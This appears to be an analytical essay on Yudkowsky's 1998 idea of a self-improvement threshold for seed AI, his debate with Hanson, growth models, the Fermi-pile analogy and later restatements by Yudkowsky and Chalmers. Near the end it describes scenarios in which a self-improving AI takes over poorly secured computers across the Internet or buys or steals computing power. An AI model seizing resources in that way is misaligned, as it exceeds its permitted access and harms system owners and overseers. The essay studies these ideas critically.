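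An AI at the threshold might need a hundred times the power of the human brain. It could take up a tenth of the Internet as it would be twenty years later and still run extremely slowly. But if it then became as efficient as the process that wires the brain, it would need only 1% of its computers to maintain its existing intelligence, and it could use the other 99% to become suddenly much more intelligent.

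Alternatively, human programmers might be more efficient than that process, and the AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. This AI would have little waste to remove and no spare computers. It could stay at the human level for years, while the available computing power doubled two or three times. Yudkowsky thought it would eventually break through, and guessed that this would take ten years at most.

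A less efficient first AI would have more room to improve itself. If it needed a hundred times the brain's computing power to think at a human level, we would know from the brain that a large saving was possible. But the AI might not be able to find that saving, because a program that wastes 99% of its computing power may also be bad at programming.

Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the ten-year limit. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, it grows 32 to 100 times in a decade, so the second AI would end up with roughly 3 to 10 times the power of the brain. In the simple model where intelligence is power times efficiency, its loop gain would also grow 32 to 100 times, other things being equal. Even an AI that stalled at a loop gain of 0.04 would then pass the Transcend Point within the decade. But in the simplest version of Burtsev's model, extra power leaves the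 ratio unchanged, so the AI could wait forever without passing it. The ten-year limit therefore depends on the assumption that more power makes the loop stronger.

Considering architecture and power together, Yudkowsky forecast a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards". The snap would begin below the human level, pass it quickly, and stop once the AI was intelligent enough to build fast infrastructure such as nanotechnology. If he was right, the AI would at first seem stuck well short of human ability, and its slow progress would give people little warning of the snap.

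### What happened instead

AI developed in a different order. Large language models, which most leading AI systems now run on, gained their abilities mainly because people trained larger networks on more data with more computing power. They became good at programming without first having to understand and redesign themselves. Yudkowsky had a different kind of AI in mind. In September 1998, he wrote that his AI was based on neither neural networks nor rule-based systems, and that human brains used "more powerful principles" than the neural networks of a flatworm.

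It also became less clear what understanding one's own architecture would mean. The basic design of a language model is short and public, and current models can explain it and write a working version. But most of a model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and neither people nor models can read these the way a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose abilities were mostly written as code, so an AI that understood its design would also understand its abilities.

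Models that can explain their own design have not begun to improve themselves rapidly as a result, so that level of understanding isn't enough. The 1998 guess could still be right if the threshold requires an AI to invent better designs rather than reproduce a known one.

A less prominent remark in the same essay has held up better. Yudkowsky argued that giving more neurons to a mental ability would improve it greatly, even with no change in architecture, and that AIs would benefit in the same way from more computing power in their search processes. His evidence for the claim about neurons was thin. He said he had personally witnessed it and that it was hard to prove. But language models did improve in a similar way, except that people paid for the extra computers, so there was no self-improvement loop.

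Lenat's diagnosis looks better too. Language models absorbed vast knowledge before they became good at much else, although they got it from text rather than from people typing in facts. Yet they still need someone to judge the results, as Lenat did every morning. In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang calls verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. Yang warns that the process may stop after the first round if an AI can't tell whether its new code is good.

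### Self-reference as the threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang return to the idea that programs still need self-knowledge to cross the threshold. They start from the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s studied machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler ones, but that above this level each machine can build a more complex one, and the process can become "explosive". His design for a self-copying machine included a complete description of the machine. For software, Zhang and colleagues replace copying with introspection, by which they mean a program's ability to simulate itself.

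A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the code of a program and always returns the code of a program. Then there is some program e that does exactly what f(e) does:

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ means what e computes, and ≃ means that the two programs give the same results. The program e therefore behaves as if it had read its own code and applied f to it. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, because a simulation might otherwise never end, then scores the result and produces a modified version of the program. The theorem then gives a program that does this to itself. A sorting program of this kind could run a copy of itself on test lists, find that it was slow on nearly sorted lists, and write a successor with a shortcut for them. The successor could then repeat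 the process.

They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a program like this. They also prove the narrower result that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a description of its whole working body and a means of interpreting it.

Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models fall short. The models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but they predict their own behavior poorly, detect their own errors unreliably, and level off after a few rounds of trying to improve themselves. The researchers call this "quasi-introspection". They find no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too large for a model to take in at once.

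Zhang and colleagues' conjecture resembles Yudkowsky's 1998 guess, and they cite his later work on seed AI, but the conjecture does little to support the guess. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would improve sharply once it understood its architecture. The conjecture covers only what an AI needs before it can keep modifying itself, and Zhang and colleagues say that meeting this condition doesn't guarantee better performance. They also prove that an introspective program can eventually turn itself into any other program, including worse ones.

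Simulating oneself also differs from understanding one's design, since a program can run a copy of its own code without knowing why the code works. An AI that understood AI design very well could build a better successor on completely different principles without having a full description of itself, and so pass Yudkowsky's barrier but not theirs.

Their evidence from existing systems is ambiguous as well. A lack of introspection could explain why attempts at self-improvement level off so quickly, but so could unreliable feedback, which Zhang and colleagues call the primary bottleneck. They also treat model collapse, the loss of variety when models train on the output of other models, as a separate cause. An experiment could test these explanations by giving one system better access to its own workings and another better feedback, then comparing how long each keeps improving.

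## Must a self-improving AI either surge or stall?

Yudkowsky's forecast of a bottleneck followed by a snap was one case of a more general claim that a seed AI can't improve slowly and steadily on its own. On 8 September 1998, the day after he announced the argument, Yudkowsky told Hanson that the AI's path would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He expected any slow progress to come from the programmers or from added computing power. He reasoned that each gain in intelligence either raises efficiency enough to keep the self-improvement going or doesn't. If he was wrong, an AI could pass the Transcend Point without anyone seeing more than a modest speed-up.

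Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this until 28 September. The exchange looks longer because Yudkowsky accidentally sent two of his letters to Hanson alone and forwarded them to the list on 1 October. Hanson began with the growth of human abilities over the last hundred thousand years. He argued that people make the easy improvements first, that the whole economy improves together, and that most growth comes from many small improvements. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long run of big, easy ones.

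### How many big insights are there?

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence for snaps was historical. He saw AI research as a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". The wins he named were the speech-recognition program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-finding program Copycat, and EURISKO. He thought evolution worked in much the same way, with long periods of stability and then a sudden leap, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe.

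Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, anyone who understood a single page describing them would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But people needed years of reading and practice, he argued. Lenat himself had concluded after EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge.

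Yudkowsky wrote the page, giving each of his five examples one line. He described neural networks as catching a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that the essential insight of general relativity fits into two sentences, although understanding them takes years. He rejected Lenat's conclusion, writing that "Lenat's wrong" because Cyc had failed all its major goals.

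The relativity example helps Hanson more than Yudkowsky. If two sentences are useless to a reader without years of study, much of their usefulness depends on what the reader learns during those years. Cyc's troubles count against Lenat's way of collecting knowledge, but they don't show that a few big insights would have done better.

Yudkowsky also cited a press release about a paper by the biologist H. Allen Orr, in which adaptation takes a few large mutations and many small ones. Hanson (1998) read the paper and found that Orr assumes a sudden change in the environment, so it couldn't be evidence that evolution happens in bursts. After the change, the population moves towards a new optimum in steps that start large and get smaller.

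Hanson thought AI research had gone the same way. Researchers came across the big ideas early and then found them less and less often. Better hardware still allowed a few more, but none that made AI programs ten times as productive on average. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this as a description of the field so far, though he was sure that some big wins remained. He then argued that there was reason to expect snaps even without big wins, because self-improvement involves positive feedback, which "generally turns even a smooth curve steep/flat". Most of the later argument was about this.

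### Growth rates and levels

Hanson accepted that there had been past breakthroughs, but he thought they had changed growth rates and had not produced sudden jumps in level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, didn't rise a hundredfold in a few years. Suppose an economy of size 100 has been growing by 1% a year. If its growth rate jumps to 10%, its size will be 110 after a year instead of 101. If its level jumps, its size might be 10,000 after a few weeks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected of AI.

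Hanson did think that much faster growth was possible. That June, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had suggested that the world economy might enter a fast-growth mode in roughly a century and a half.

Yudkowsky returned to his point that human intelligence had grown without a feedback loop. Smarter people produced more culture and larger populations, but they didn't evolve faster or become smarter still as a result. This is a good reply about brains, but it doesn't address culture, which Hanson had raised in the same message. Cultures choose what to teach their young and so change themselves, and Hanson called them as "self-enhancing" as anyone could like. A society with better schools, for example, can train better teachers. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is C being optimized by C, and it has gone on for thousands of years.

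Yudkowsky answered that agriculture, cities and the printing press had been big wins too, and that people miss them when they look at too short a period. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a loop of this kind never led to runaway improvement.

### The argument in equations

Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, called the feedback argument muddled. Positive feedback had existed for a long time, and people had been redesigning AI programs for a long time, so neither suggested a break with history. Yudkowsky restated the argument in terms of power, optimization (that is, efficiency) and intelligence, and Hanson translated it into equations:

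P' = aA(P, O, I)

O' = bB(P, O, I)

I' = cC(P, O, I)

P, O and I are the AI's power, optimization and intelligence, and a prime means the rate of change over time. The AI spends shares a, b and c of its time improving P, O and I. A, B and C are the rates at which it would improve each one if it did nothing else, and all three rates depend on the current values of P, O and I. If B is 4 points a week and the AI spends half its time on optimization, O rises by 2 points a week.

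Yudkowsky replied, "Exactly," and described the three kinds of work as redesigning chips, optimizing existing abilities and designing new ones. In *Singularity Analysis*, power and efficiency together produce intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply differs slightly, because the AI can also raise its intelligence directly by inventing abilities.

He made some amendments. He preferred A' to A because he thought of A as the best chip the AI could design, not as a rate of improvement. He was willing to keep Hanson's notation and set the AI's contribution to zero until it became a competent chip researcher. He also replaced smooth growth with steps. With power and optimization fixed, the gains in intelligence are:

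gain 1 = C(P, O, I)

gain 2 = C(P, O, I + gain 1)

gain 3 = C(P, O, I + gain 1 + gain 2)

The total improvement is the sum of these gains. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI's basic strategy would be to improve its intelligence until it got stuck, then its optimization until it got stuck, and to keep alternating. If it was stuck on both at once and couldn't design better chips either, it had reached a "triple bottleneck".

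Suppose an AI starts with 20 points of intelligence and 20 of optimization. It can raise its intelligence to 20 points plus half its optimization, and its optimization to 20 points plus half its intelligence. If it alternates between the two, intelligence rises to 30, optimization to 35, intelligence to 37.5 and optimization to 38.75, with both approaching 40. If designing better chips takes an intelligence of 38, the AI can do it after improving its intelligence three times. If designing them takes 50, the AI ends in a triple bottleneck. Alternating gets the AI past several places where it would otherwise have stopped, but it may still reach one it can't get past.

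Yudkowsky still expected the final one to come only at the level needed for nanotechnology, even for an AI limited to 10¹³ operations per second. Hanson had asked for an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, but Yudkowsky's reply was a forecast of how far one would go.

### "Either flat or sharp"

Yudkowsky's general argument was that for "any reasonable function" f, solving y' = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". Here y is the AI's ability, and f(y) is how fast an AI of that ability improves itself.

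Three simple functions are enough to test this. In the table, y starts at 1, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | y' = √y | y' = y | y' = y(1 − y/1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | 129 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | 957 |
| 20 | 121 | 485 million | 1,000 |

With y' = √y, growth is quadratic, so y is (1 + s/2)² after time s. The curve isn't flat, because the AI gains more in each unit of time than in the one before. But it is hardly sharp either, because each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

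This AI would even count as past the Transcend Point. In Yudkowsky's stepwise version, its gains are 1, 1.41, 1.85, 2.29 and so on. Each is larger than the last, so the AI meets his strict condition in every round. But its percentage gain falls from 100% in the first round to about 2% after 100 rounds, when it has about 2,500 points and is gaining about 50 a round.

With y' = y, growth is exponential. Yudkowsky himself used this equation to describe ordinary technological progress, "the exponential growth we all know and love". An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. An AI that doubles its ability every hour follows the same equation with a different constant, so the form of the equation doesn't determine whether people would call the growth sharp.

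The last column is a logistic curve, which is close to exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, here 1,000. It is the nearest of the three to Yudkowsky's forecast because it rises sharply and then stops. But on this curve the same AI both surges and stalls, so the important question is how high the ceiling is.

If f is continuous and y starts out rising, y must either approach a level where f is zero or eventually pass every limit. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the gains either continue or peter out, but he was wrong to treat continued growth as fast growth.

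### An equation that reaches infinity

Yudkowsky also gave an example of explosive growth. When intelligence is constant, he wrote, technology t follows t' = t. If intelligence depends on technology (i = t) and sets the rate of exponential growth, "a more realistic model" is t' = e^t. He gave the solution as −log(−t), with t standing for both technology and time. With s for time, it is:

t = −log(C − s)

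C is a constant that depends on the starting point. The solution is correct because its rate of change is 1/(C − s), which equals e^t. If t starts at 0, C is 1. Technology then reaches 2.3 at time 0.9, 4.6 at time 0.99 and 6.9 at time 0.999, and goes to infinity at time 1.

The equation t' = e^t doesn't follow from his assumptions. If the growth rate equals intelligence and intelligence equals technology, the equation should be t' = t². It becomes t' = e^t only if t is the logarithm of technology, but then ordinary exponential growth would be t' = 1 instead of t' = t. Perhaps he switched between the two scales without noticing. The error makes little difference to his point, because t reaches infinity in finite time under both equations.

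Hanson made a more damaging objection that evening. The general form of the equation is t' = ae^(b(t + c)), and substantial growth could still take centuries, depending on the constants. For example, if b is 1, c is 0 and a is 0.001 per year, technology (t) takes 1,000 years to reach infinity. After 500 years, t has risen only from 0 to 0.7.

Yudkowsky conceded almost at once that the equation was "just as worthless as the Argument from Moore's Law". In that argument, from one of his earlier web pages, computers take over the work of designing computers, and their speed doubles after two years, then after one more, then after six months, and so on to infinity. Hanson had objected that computing hardware didn't improve at all for most of history while humanity grew, and that doubling the number of researchers probably wouldn't double the pace. Yudkowsky had disowned the argument before he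 offered t' = e^t, and he now wanted to return to the feedback between optimization and intelligence.

### What would rescue the claim

The next day, Hanson asked about the shape of C, the function that gives the AI's rate of improvement in intelligence. Suppose an AI with no intelligence makes no improvements. If C is concave, like the square root in the table, each extra point of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the one before, and growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, each point adds more, and growth is faster than exponential, though it may still be very slow for a long time. Hanson asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic.

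Yudkowsky answered by reposting part of a message he had sent a few hours earlier. Hanson was not impressed. In the reposted text, Yudkowsky argued that an AI can't keep gaining from the same optimization trick, just as someone can't shrink a file to a single byte by compressing it repeatedly. After a small gain, the AI has only the tricks it has already used, so its next gain is probably zero. A big gain frees enough computing power for a major redesign, which is likely to bring another big gain.

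"Flat or sharp" is about right if we also assume that gains below a certain size lead to nothing and gains above it lead to others at least as large. Some programs may behave this way. But a medium-sized gain could also give the AI one or two new tricks, and then one or two more, and Yudkowsky didn't explain why that would be unrealistic.

Yudkowsky also needed an assumption about speed, because even a major jump could take centuries. He argued that an AI would differ so much from a human brain in speed and processing power that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if the jump looked slow and steady to people. It would more likely be so fast that it seemed almost instantaneous, or so slow that they noticed no progress.

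The size of the coincidence depends on the range of possible speeds. Suppose a jump could take anywhere from one second to 10,000 years, with every tenfold range in between equally likely. It would then have about a 22% chance of taking between a month and thirty years. Yudkowsky also saw that the speed might not be a coincidence, since human programmers might be unable to work on anything that happened much faster or slower. If people test each new version, or build the computers it runs on, the process can't go much faster than they do.

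### Easy improvements first

Hanson's best reason for doubting that C is strongly convex was his original point about easy improvements. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI with a list of ideas, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can implement and perhaps evaluate each idea faster. But it will sensibly try the easiest and most promising ideas first, so later it has to go through more failures to find a success, and each success takes more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than these difficulties.

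The result depends on how much harder the problems get. Suppose the first success takes a day, and each success makes the AI 10% better and 10% faster.

| Extra work for each new success | Time to become 117 times better (50 successes) | Time to become 13,781 times better (100 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 22 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 100 days |
| 21% | 3.2 years | 377 years |

If each problem is 5% harder than the last, the AI's abilities outgrow its problems and each success comes sooner than the one before. At 10%, growth is exponential. At 21%, each success takes 10% longer than the one before and adds 10% more, so the AI improves by the same amount every day. Yudkowsky had written that he could see no realistic way to get such steady progress from his model, but Hanson's list of ideas provides one.

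Yudkowsky was delighted to get "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". He agreed that an AI at a single level of intelligence would find progress easy at first and harder later, but he counted all of that as a single increment. To him, the main question was whether that increment raised the AI to a new level, and he expected the important steps to be changes in architecture.

Hanson replied that the same argument applied to architecture, since the programmers would have a list of possible changes and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky said he meant the levels the AI reached by itself, where every jump in intelligence would let it write a new list. Hanson granted that an AI could add ideas to its list and rank them again, but said the same was true of many familiar kinds of growth, which had rarely become faster than exponential.

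Yudkowsky's reply answers the simplest form of the objection, in which the AI has a fixed list of ideas and runs out. It doesn't settle whether each new list is good enough to make up for the easy ideas already used. The rows of the table could equally describe a series of lists, each harder to work through than the last, and the pace would depend on the same percentages, which nobody in the exchange had measured. Fifteen years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky proposed formalizing "return on investment curves" as the next step, which is close to what Hanson had been asking for.

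### One mind or many?

Hanson had also said that growth was social, and Yudkowsky's letter of 27 September gave a reason why a single AI might behave differently. Yudkowsky wrote that a society advances at a fairly constant pace because its members vary so much. When it is stuck, a genius eventually comes along, but the genius's breakthrough doesn't keep building on itself, because even geniuses have a limited number of insights and pass their prime.

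He asked Hanson to imagine that all the world's physicists were linked and had exactly the same intelligence. They wouldn't discover Newton's theory of gravity until they were all as intelligent as Newton. They would then stay at that level, producing a spurt of ideas that leveled off, until they all became as intelligent as Einstein.

This is probably Yudkowsky's best answer in the exchange. He explains how human progress could be smooth even if any one mind would progress in jumps, so the smoothness of history is weaker evidence against snaps than Hanson assumed. But his answer also makes long stalls more likely, because the linked physicists can't count on a lone Einstein to end one. It also depends on the AI having a single level of intelligence, which Yudkowsky admitted "isn't necessarily true". A project that combined many different AIs with human researchers would be more like a society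 than the linked physicists.

### Could history be evidence at all?

On 17 September, Hanson had listed ways that intelligence or ability grows, including evolution, economic growth, animal learning, the growth of cities, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware. He asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course." He thought reasoning by analogy was worthless whichever side it favored, though a week earlier he had supported his own view with the Cro-Magnons, the printing press and the history of AI.

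Yudkowsky (1998) went further on 25 September in *Professional intuitions*. He wrote that his null hypothesis was that no analogies hold between intelligence and superintelligence, and that it was up to Hanson to prove otherwise. When Hanson asked how fast a civilization with nanotechnology would turn the planet into a computer, Yudkowsky replied by asking why it would go slowly "just to obey some equation derived from agriculture".

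Hanson replied that economists knew about far more than agriculture. He added that if no analogies held, Yudkowsky had no basis for any claim about the growth, including how fast it would be. Hanson was right about this, because throwing out history removes a reason to expect slow growth without giving us one to expect fast growth.

When Yudkowsky pictured his design, he saw many chances to save computing power by storing results for reuse, and he believed an intelligent compiler could shrink the program to a tenth of its size. Even if he was right, that would be a single gain, and it wouldn't show how big the next one would be or how long it would take.

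So Yudkowsky never really answered Hanson's points about culture and computer hardware. A culture can improve how it teaches, and engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Both are loops in which progress helps produce more progress, and neither had produced a sudden jump in level. Yudkowsky could have argued that people are a slow part of both loops and that a seed AI would do without them. His remarks about linked physicists come close to this, but he didn't develop them into an argument about speed. In his message of 28 September, apparently the last in the exchange, Hanson asked again whether there were any arguments for expecting AI to be different. He and Yudkowsky were still debating this ten years later.

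## How was the threshold restated after 1998?

Yudkowsky writes on his website that he considers everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the texts that introduced the two points. He also tells readers to forget the word "Singularity", which he thinks has picked up too many unsavory connotations. He stopped using the names Transcend Point and Singularity Point.

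Yudkowsky didn't go through his old texts and mark the mistakes, so the best guide to what he still believed is what he repeated. In 2008 and again in 2013, he described the self-improvement loop and claimed that an AI would either stall or surge. He kept a looser version of the distinction between power and efficiency, but he seems to have dropped the Inflexion Point.

### Open-ended self-improvement

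In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky turned to how to make a seed AI benevolent. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) contains the first careful restatement of the threshold. It falls just inside the period of his work that he disowned. Most of the paper is a theory of how to build a general AI, which he no longer considers useful for that purpose. The last part is about what a seed AI would do if somebody built one.

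He first distinguished weak from strong self-improvement, which bears on Hanson's old objection about culture. In a "weakly self-improving" process, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. Human culture is one example, because each discovery makes others easier while the brains making the discoveries hardly change. In a "strongly self-improving" process, such as a seed AI, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent.

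He concluded that the exponential growth of culture set neither a minimum for how fast an AI would grow early on nor a maximum for how fast it would grow later, because nothing in nature had ever improved itself in the strong sense. He expected the programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages.

The new threshold was "open-ended self-improvement", the point beyond which an AI can keep progressing without human programmers. By the time such an AI has made every improvement it can see, it has become intelligent enough to see new ones. Yudkowsky called this the "ladder question", an image he had used with Hanson.

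He also described four stages on the way there. At the first stage, an AI has a fixed set of routines, like a compiler, and stops when it has applied them all. At the second, it can search for further improvements, but needs exponentially more computing power for each further gain of the same size. At the third, it always has more ideas than it can get through, but only the programmers can make it smart enough to think of new kinds of ideas. At the fourth, its own improvements sometimes open up a new set of possibilities.

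Open-ended self-improvement resembles the Transcend Point, since both depend on whether one gain leads to the next. But Yudkowsky no longer required power to stay fixed, and he set no separate threshold for hardware. He also gave up the guess that an AI would cross the threshold when it understood its own architecture. In the 2002 account, an AI with that understanding can invent new parts for itself, but they may be no better than the ones its programmers wrote. He now wrote that "we have no idea" where the threshold lies, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

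He was more confident that an AI wouldn't stay at the human level for long. He thought it would be too much of a coincidence if every route to further improvement closed at exactly the level of the first species to produce computer scientists. This argument is reasonable for an AI that people design from scratch, but weaker for one that learns mostly from human writing, because then there is a reason for progress to slow near the human level.

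### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky next restated the threshold in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The chapter compares a self-improving AI with the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942, and its numbers come from that reactor.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another is called k. This corresponds to the loop gain, and the threshold is again 1. Fermi's team raised k slowly by adding layers to the pile, and Fermi calculated that it would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Cadmium-covered rods absorbed neutrons and held the reaction back until everyone was ready.

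On 2 December, Fermi's team pulled out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and then leveled off. In mid-afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes, a total of 14 doublings, or growth of about 16,000 times.

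Yudkowsky thought there was a "huge difference" between an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. The physicists who built Fermi's pile had got from the first figure to the second by slow, steady work, so he argued that slow progress in AI research did not rule out a sudden change. He is right about where the two reactions end up, but 100 generations after a burst of neutrons, the first would still have 94% of its original strength and the second would have only 106%. Those 100 generations took about ten seconds in Fermi's pile. If each round of an AI's self-improvement lasted a month, 100 rounds would take more than eight years.

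The pile was controllable only because a few of the neutrons are delayed. In Yudkowsky's figures, 100 fissions release 242 neutrons almost immediately and another 1.58 about ten seconds later, on average. The delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation from a ten-thousandth of a second to about a tenth of a second. Two minutes is then 1,200 generations, enough for the reaction to double at a k of 1.0006 (1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2). If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, a condition called "prompt critical", the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown 16,000-fold in under two seconds.

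In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky put the multiplication factor (k) for prompt neutrons alone at 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't have sustained itself without the delayed ones. Similarly, some AIs might need both quick gains from better code and slow gains from better chips. An AI past the Transcend Point is more like a prompt-critical pile, because the quick gains are enough to sustain its self-improvement. But a pile becomes critical with the help of delayed neutrons before it becomes prompt critical, whereas in 1998 Yudkowsky expected the AI to take off on code alone and start improving its chips later.

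The comparison is also seriously limited because a seed AI would change its own loop gain with every improvement. In Fermi's pile, the arrangement of uranium and rods set k, and the neutrons didn't change it. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) acknowledged part of the problem, writing that an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so its growth would be less regular than a pile's. He suggested taking a broad view and considering the AI's average k. But we can't tell from an average over past improvements when the next one will be harder to find.

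By 2008, Yudkowsky's main concern was the danger of self-improving AI, and this affected how he treated the threshold. He gave three reasons for assuming that jumps in intelligence could be arbitrarily large. Two were about safety rather than evidence for the jumps: it was the cautious assumption, and it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand. The third was that he thought large jumps were probable.

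### The keyhole

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* was part of a new debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, which they later published as a book. A reader named Tyrrell objected that Hanson had no reason to dispute anything in the story of the pile. Fermi could predict from theory which layer would matter, and Tyrrell thought that Hanson, with his model of economic growth, was more like Fermi than Yudkowsky was. Neither side had a calculation like Fermi's, and another reader answered that Fermi had known the precise mechanism, while Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events.

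On 2 December, Yudkowsky restated his old claim that growth would be either flat or sharp, while defending the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly superhuman too quickly for people to react. He thought a soft takeoff, slow enough for people to follow, would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In the same post, he wrote that nobody could predict a takeoff's course quantitatively, because feedback would magnify every small leap and bottleneck.

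A reader named Phil asked how Yudkowsky could say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months if he couldn't make quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Apophis, an asteroid that could hit Earth on a later orbit only if it first passed through a small region of space. Astronomers can estimate the size of that region without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. The reply is fair in principle, but Yudkowsky hadn't estimated how narrow a range of conditions would produce a six-month takeoff.

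Suppose that in a soft takeoff, the size of an AI's gains doubles somewhere between once a year and once a decade. The table shows roughly what constant loop gain would produce each pace.

| Length of a round | Doubling every ten years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.000008 | 1.00008 |
| One month | 1.006 | 1.06 |
| One year | 1.07 | 2 |

Yudkowsky's argument depends on short rounds of self-improvement. He has a point if a round takes an hour, because only a tiny range of loop gains would then produce a soft takeoff, but if a round takes a year, any gain from 1.07 to 2 will do. Phil went on to say something similar, that people would do the early work on the AI, possibly for years, and that it would rely on the human economy for parts even after that.

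Yudkowsky imagined a slow AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already thought of, so it takes over poorly secured computers across the Internet. If 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. He thought this could push an AI past the threshold, as adding uranium can make a nuclear pile go critical. Such an AI would increase its own computing power long before it could design a chip, which blurs the 1998 distinction between the Transcend Point and the Singularity Point.

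Yudkowsky also restated his guess about architecture, with a higher threshold. He now expected the real surge when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. He thought this would take roughly human-level ability, though he allowed that the process might begin at a lower level.

### One AI or a whole economy?

Hanson thought that AIs would improve together, as parts of an economy. In Yudkowsky's 2013 version of this view, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. Most improvements to any one AI come from other AIs and from researchers who publish their results. An AI that finds a good trick usually gains more by selling it than by keeping it to itself, just as Stephen King gains more by selling his novels.

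The whole economy could then be past the threshold while each AI in it was far below it, as with the laboratories in Burtsev's model. Growth would speed up everywhere, and Hanson forecast a world economy that doubled in between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky replied that this depends on whether improvements can spread. China can import knowledge, which helps it grow faster than Australia. Chimpanzees couldn't import the genes that made our ancestors more intelligent, so they fell further behind. He expected AI designs to be so different from one another that improvements wouldn't transfer easily. Hanson argued that successful methods would replace the others and leave AIs similar enough to trade.

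By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared what they found, and he no longer thought Hanson's scenario "completely unthinkable". He still expected one project to pull ahead, mainly because he expected returns so large that a lead of a few days would become decisive.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

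The philosopher David Chalmers gave the closest counterpart to the Transcend Point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued from human-level AI to "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and then to "AI++", which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The step to AI++ needs his proportionality thesis. In a 2012 formulation that Yudkowsky quotes, the thesis holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

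Chalmers's condition is a loop gain of 1, which nearly matches Yudkowsky's strict condition of 1998. But Chalmers needs the condition to hold all the way up to AI++, while the Transcend Point is only where it begins to hold. His version also covers any method of building a more intelligent successor, so better chips count as much as better code. It has the same problem with units as the original. An AI at 100 points reaches 200 after ten more generations if δ is 10 points, but about 259 if δ is 10%.

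Chalmers took diminishing returns seriously but thought that returns might just as well increase. His example was Alan Turing, whose abilities were not so far above an average person's but who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the result. But it provides little support for the thesis, because Turing's computer was not better than Turing at designing computers.

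### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem. The term refers to using intelligence to obtain more intelligence, through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He described three possible outcomes in terms borrowed from nuclear piles.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In Yudkowsky's example, an amount of work w returns only log(w), and reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work first return 6.908. Reinvestment raises this to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. If k is just above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't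 confirmed the description.

The "intelligence explosion" needs a prompt k well above 1, and this account of it restates the Transcend Point without using the name. The AI rewrites its software and uses computers that it already has or can quickly obtain, without waiting for new chip factories, until it can develop nanotechnology, perhaps by working out how proteins fold. It builds much faster hardware only after that. The main change from 1998 is that the AI can buy or steal computing power along the way.

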